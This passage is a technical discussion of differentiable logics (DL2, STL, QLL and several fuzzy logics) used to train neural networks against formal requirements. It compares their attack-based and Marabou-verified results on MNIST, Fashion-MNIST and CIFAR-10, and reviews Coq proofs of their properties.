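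Flinkow and colleagues attribute STL's lag behind QLL to slopes that point in a different direction from those of the exact maximum. By STL's published formula with ν = 5, two parts violated by 2 and 1 have a combined loss of 1.94. If training halves the smaller violation to 0.5, the loss rises to 1.98. STL therefore slightly discourages reducing the smaller violation, although it formally counts as shadow-lifting. The misdirected slope is only about a tenth as large as the slope for the larger violation, so it may not explain why STL had no proofs on classification robustness at the full radius.

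### A loss that stops at satisfaction

Strong classification robustness gives the clearest evidence about flat losses, because it has no connectives. If the correct class scores s and the threshold is δ, STL and QLL both use the loss δ − s, and DL2 differs only in cutting it off at 0, which gives max(δ − s, 0).

The 2026 study used a threshold of 0.7 and a radius of 0.1 on MNIST, and 0.6 and 0.2 on Fashion-MNIST. STL and QLL share a row because their results are identical. The refuted share is 100 minus the verified and unknown shares.

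| Dataset | Training | Label correct (%) | Passes attack with QLL's loss (%) | Verified (%) | Refuted (%) | Unknown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Baseline | 97.6 | 19.3 | 2.0 ± 1.9 | 83.8 | 14.2 |
| MNIST | DL2 | 97.6 | 62.7 | 24.2 ± 10.3 | 46.6 | 29.2 |
| MNIST | STL and QLL | 97.5 | 100.0 | 93.4 ± 9.4 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Baseline | 87.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 99.4 | 0.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | DL2 | 87.0 | 39.4 | 15.2 ± 9.3 | 67.0 | 17.8 |
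| Fashion-MNIST | STL and QLL | 86.7 | 100.0 | 99.0 ± 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Marabou found no counterexample for any STL or QLL network on either dataset. With DL2, it refuted the requirement for almost half the MNIST pictures and two-thirds of the Fashion-MNIST pictures. DL2 had scored 100 per cent on both datasets under the own-loss attack.

Flinkow and colleagues suggest two causes: the loss covers the whole real line, which matches the range of cross-entropy, the prediction loss, and it still has a slope after the requirement is met. The first suggestion doesn't work, because the cross-entropy of a labelled picture can't be negative, so its range is closer to DL2's. The slope is the better explanation, since QLL's loss on classification robustness can't be negative either, yet QLL had the highest verified satisfaction there.

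A loss that still has a slope once the requirement is satisfied can help in two ways. The attack can search for violations from a point where the requirement holds, and training can keep increasing the network's margin. The experiment changes both at once, so it can't show which matters more.

A margin above the threshold could make the property easier to prove. Suppose the lowest score of the correct class anywhere in the region is 0.8, the threshold is 0.7, and the verifier's first estimate of that minimum is too low by 0.5. The estimate is then 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the verifier has to split the problem into cases and may run out of time. If the lowest score is 3, the same error gives an estimate of 2.5, which is enough for a proof.

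A margin also protects against violations that the attack misses. A network fails if the attack finds a lowest score of 0.75 but the true minimum is 0.4, whereas it still passes if the attack finds 3 and the true minimum is 2.65. On MNIST, replacing DL2's loss with the uncut loss reduced the refuted share by 46.6 percentage points and the unknown share by 22.6. Easier proofs may therefore account for part of the gain, but many more regions must have satisfied the requirement.

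However, a network can meet this requirement unusually easily by adding the same amount to all ten raw scores. This raises the correct class's score without changing the predicted probabilities or the prediction loss. The uncut loss keeps falling as the scores rise, whereas DL2's loss stops falling at the threshold. The Fashion-MNIST results fit this explanation. Marabou proved the requirement for 99.0 per cent of pictures, but the networks labelled only 86.7 per cent correctly, so some proofs almost certainly covered pictures that the networks mislabelled. The gap between 15.2 and 99.0 per cent may therefore overstate how much a margin would help with harder requirements.

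The study lacks an obvious control: DL2 with a stricter training threshold. A developer could train a network with DL2 to keep the score above 3, then verify it at 0.7. If DL2 then caught up with QLL, a margin would be enough to explain the difference, and the loss could still stop at satisfaction. If it didn't, the next experiment could test whether DL2's main problem is a poor search, by training with DL2's loss on points found by an attack on the uncut loss. The 2025 Marabou experiment doesn't provide the missing control, because it used a threshold of 3 for both training and verification.

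The explanation also predicts that STL and QLL will beat DL2 on every requirement. QLL does, but STL falls behind DL2 on MNIST classification robustness and on the clothing and footwear rule. Those requirements compare scores with each other, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't help. A loss that continues after the requirement is satisfied seems useful, but explaining QLL's results also requires an account of how QLL combines the comparisons.

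### Smooth versions of minimum and maximum

As ν and p grow, "and" in STL and QLL approaches the exact maximum of the parts' losses. In the 2026 study, Flinkow and colleagues suspect that this convergence helps training, but call their evidence inconclusive because they couldn't separate the effect of convergence from that of the range. The fuzzy logics give the idea little support, since Gödel logic uses the exact minimum and maximum, Yager logic approximates them, and product logic does neither, yet all three performed similarly.

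If closeness to the maximum helped by itself, QLL should also improve as p rises, but its verified results on clothing and footwear and on "not both" show no such trend.

STL∞, a logic that Affeldt and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper, could distinguish between the explanations. It keeps STL's unlimited range but replaces the smooth "and" with the exact minimum of the truth values. The minimum is idempotent and associative, so it can't be shadow-lifting. STL∞'s comparisons still have a slope after they hold. If networks trained with STL∞ did as well as those trained with QLL, neither shadow-lifting nor smoothness would be necessary. The 2026 study did not include STL∞.

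### Logical consistency and the slopes of "if"

A tautology, such as "P or not P", is always true in ordinary logic, but its value can fall below 1 in a fuzzy logic. In the 2025 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues measured how far it falls by averaging the tautology's value over all possible truth values of its parts. They call this measure consistency and took it from earlier work by Grespan and colleagues.

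For "P or not P", let P have the truth value x:

- Gödel's "or" gives max(x, 1 − x), which averages 0.75.
- The product "or" gives 1 − x + x², which averages 0.83.
- Łukasiewicz's "or" gives min(1, x + 1 − x), which is always 1.

Across 22 tautologies, Łukasiewicz logic had the highest average score, 0.93, and Gödel logic had the lowest, 0.60. DL2 has no score because it lacks a general negation and its basic statements are comparisons instead of truth values.

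Flinkow and colleagues also examined whether the slopes of "if A then B" match two forms of reasoning. In *modus ponens*, B follows from A, so training should make B truer when A is true. In *modus tollens*, "not A" follows from "not B", so training should make A less true when B is false. They expected modus tollens to matter more because most examples in machine learning are negative. They judged that only Reichenbach's implication follows both forms closely.

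The table compares these ideas with the 2025 attack results for if-then rules. The premise slope is the rate at which the rule's truth value changes with that of A, calculated at A = 0.5 and B = 0.1. A negative slope means training lowers A. The ranks order the seven fuzzy implications by attack-based satisfaction.

| Implication | Consistency | Premise slope | Rank, even–odd digits | Rank, CIFAR-10 | Label correct, CIFAR-10 (%) |
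|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 0.93 | −1.00 | 2 | 1 | 18.66 |
| Reichenbach, sigmoidal | 0.92 | −1.97 | 3 | 7 | 16.05 |
| Goguen | 0.87 | −0.40 | 7 | 3 | 52.50 |
| Reichenbach | 0.79 | −0.90 | 1 | 6 | 13.06 |
| Kleene–Dienes | 0.75 | −1.00 | 6 | 5 | 13.93 |
| Yager | 0.75 | −0.73 | 4 | 4 | 16.59 |
| Gödel | 0.60 | 0.00 | 5 | 2 | 58.94 |

Consistency doesn't predict either ranking. The sigmoidal Reichenbach implication has almost the highest consistency but comes last on CIFAR-10, while Gödel's implication has the lowest and comes second. Following both forms of reasoning doesn't guarantee a high rank either, since Reichenbach's implication comes first on the digits but sixth on CIFAR-10.

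The premise slope correlates with prediction accuracy on CIFAR-10. The two implications that lower a doubtful premise least, Gödel's and Goguen's, kept more than half the labels correct, while accuracy collapsed under the other five. Training imitates modus tollens by lowering the premise, but this also lets a network satisfy a rule vacuously. A slope that looks desirable in theory may therefore have caused the collapse. This pattern comes from one experiment, and the digits show no such loss of accuracy.

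Two parts of the slope analysis contain errors. Flinkow and colleagues write that Łukasiewicz's implication can never reduce confidence in the premise, but the slope of −1 in their table does reduce it. For DL2, they analyse the formula y(1 − x), which relies on a negation that DL2 doesn't have. DL2 instead multiplies two violations. In the earlier example of a dog picture, with probabilities of 0.60 for "dog", 0.05 for "cat" and 0.10 for "truck", the loss is (dog − 0.1) × (truck − cat). It falls if either factor falls, so DL2 supports both kinds of reasoning. The loss has a slope of 0.50 for the conclusion and only 0.05 for the premise, so training mostly repairs the conclusion. This may help explain why DL2 kept its accuracy on CIFAR-10.

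None of the Marabou experiments includes if-then rules like these, so the verified results can't test the slope analysis. They don't support consistency as an explanation either, because Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic, which are at opposite ends of the consistency scale, tied at 0 on MNIST classification robustness and had the same verified results on "not both". The 2025 consistency scores also don't apply to the 2026 versions of the logics. The later negation turns every truth value above 0 into 0, which lowers the average for "P or not P" to 0.50 in both Gödel and product logic.

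### What the formal proofs establish

*Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) encodes all four fuzzy logics, DL2 and STL in Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs. It proves that Gödel and product logic are sound for both full truth and full falsity. For DL2 and STL, it proves soundness only for formulas without negation.

Affeldt and colleagues completed the proof that STL is shadow-lifting, which Varnai and Dimarogonas had only sketched. The sketch omitted some cases and did not mention that the proof needs L'Hôpital's rule, a method for finding the limit of a fraction whose top and bottom both approach 0. Affeldt and colleagues also found mistakes in how their own earlier work scaled comparisons to values between 0 and 1.

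In the 2026 extension, Affeldt and colleagues asked which logics combine three traditions by having a shadow-lifting "and", a sound system of proof rules, and the structure of a *residuated lattice*. In a residuated lattice, "x and y" is at most z exactly when y is at most "if x then z". Only product logic and DL2 met all three conditions, so Affeldt and colleagues called them promising. They also argued that experiments such as those by Flinkow and colleagues can't settle which logic is suitable.

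Choosing a logic by these properties doesn't guarantee verified results either. Product logic meets all three conditions, yet its networks had no verified images on MNIST classification robustness. The proofs are about the formulas and don't establish which weights gradient descent will find.

A proven bound connecting the training loss to the requirement would be more useful here. Flinkow and colleagues say that they have no such bound for QLL, and that one would be valuable because verification takes far more computation than training. At a single point, a QLL loss of 0 or less guarantees the requirement if its comparisons are joined only by "and", because the smooth "and" is stricter than the exact one. For an "or" with two comparisons and p = 5, a loss of −0.14 or less is enough. Extending this guarantee to the region around the point is harder, because an attack can miss the highest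 loss there.
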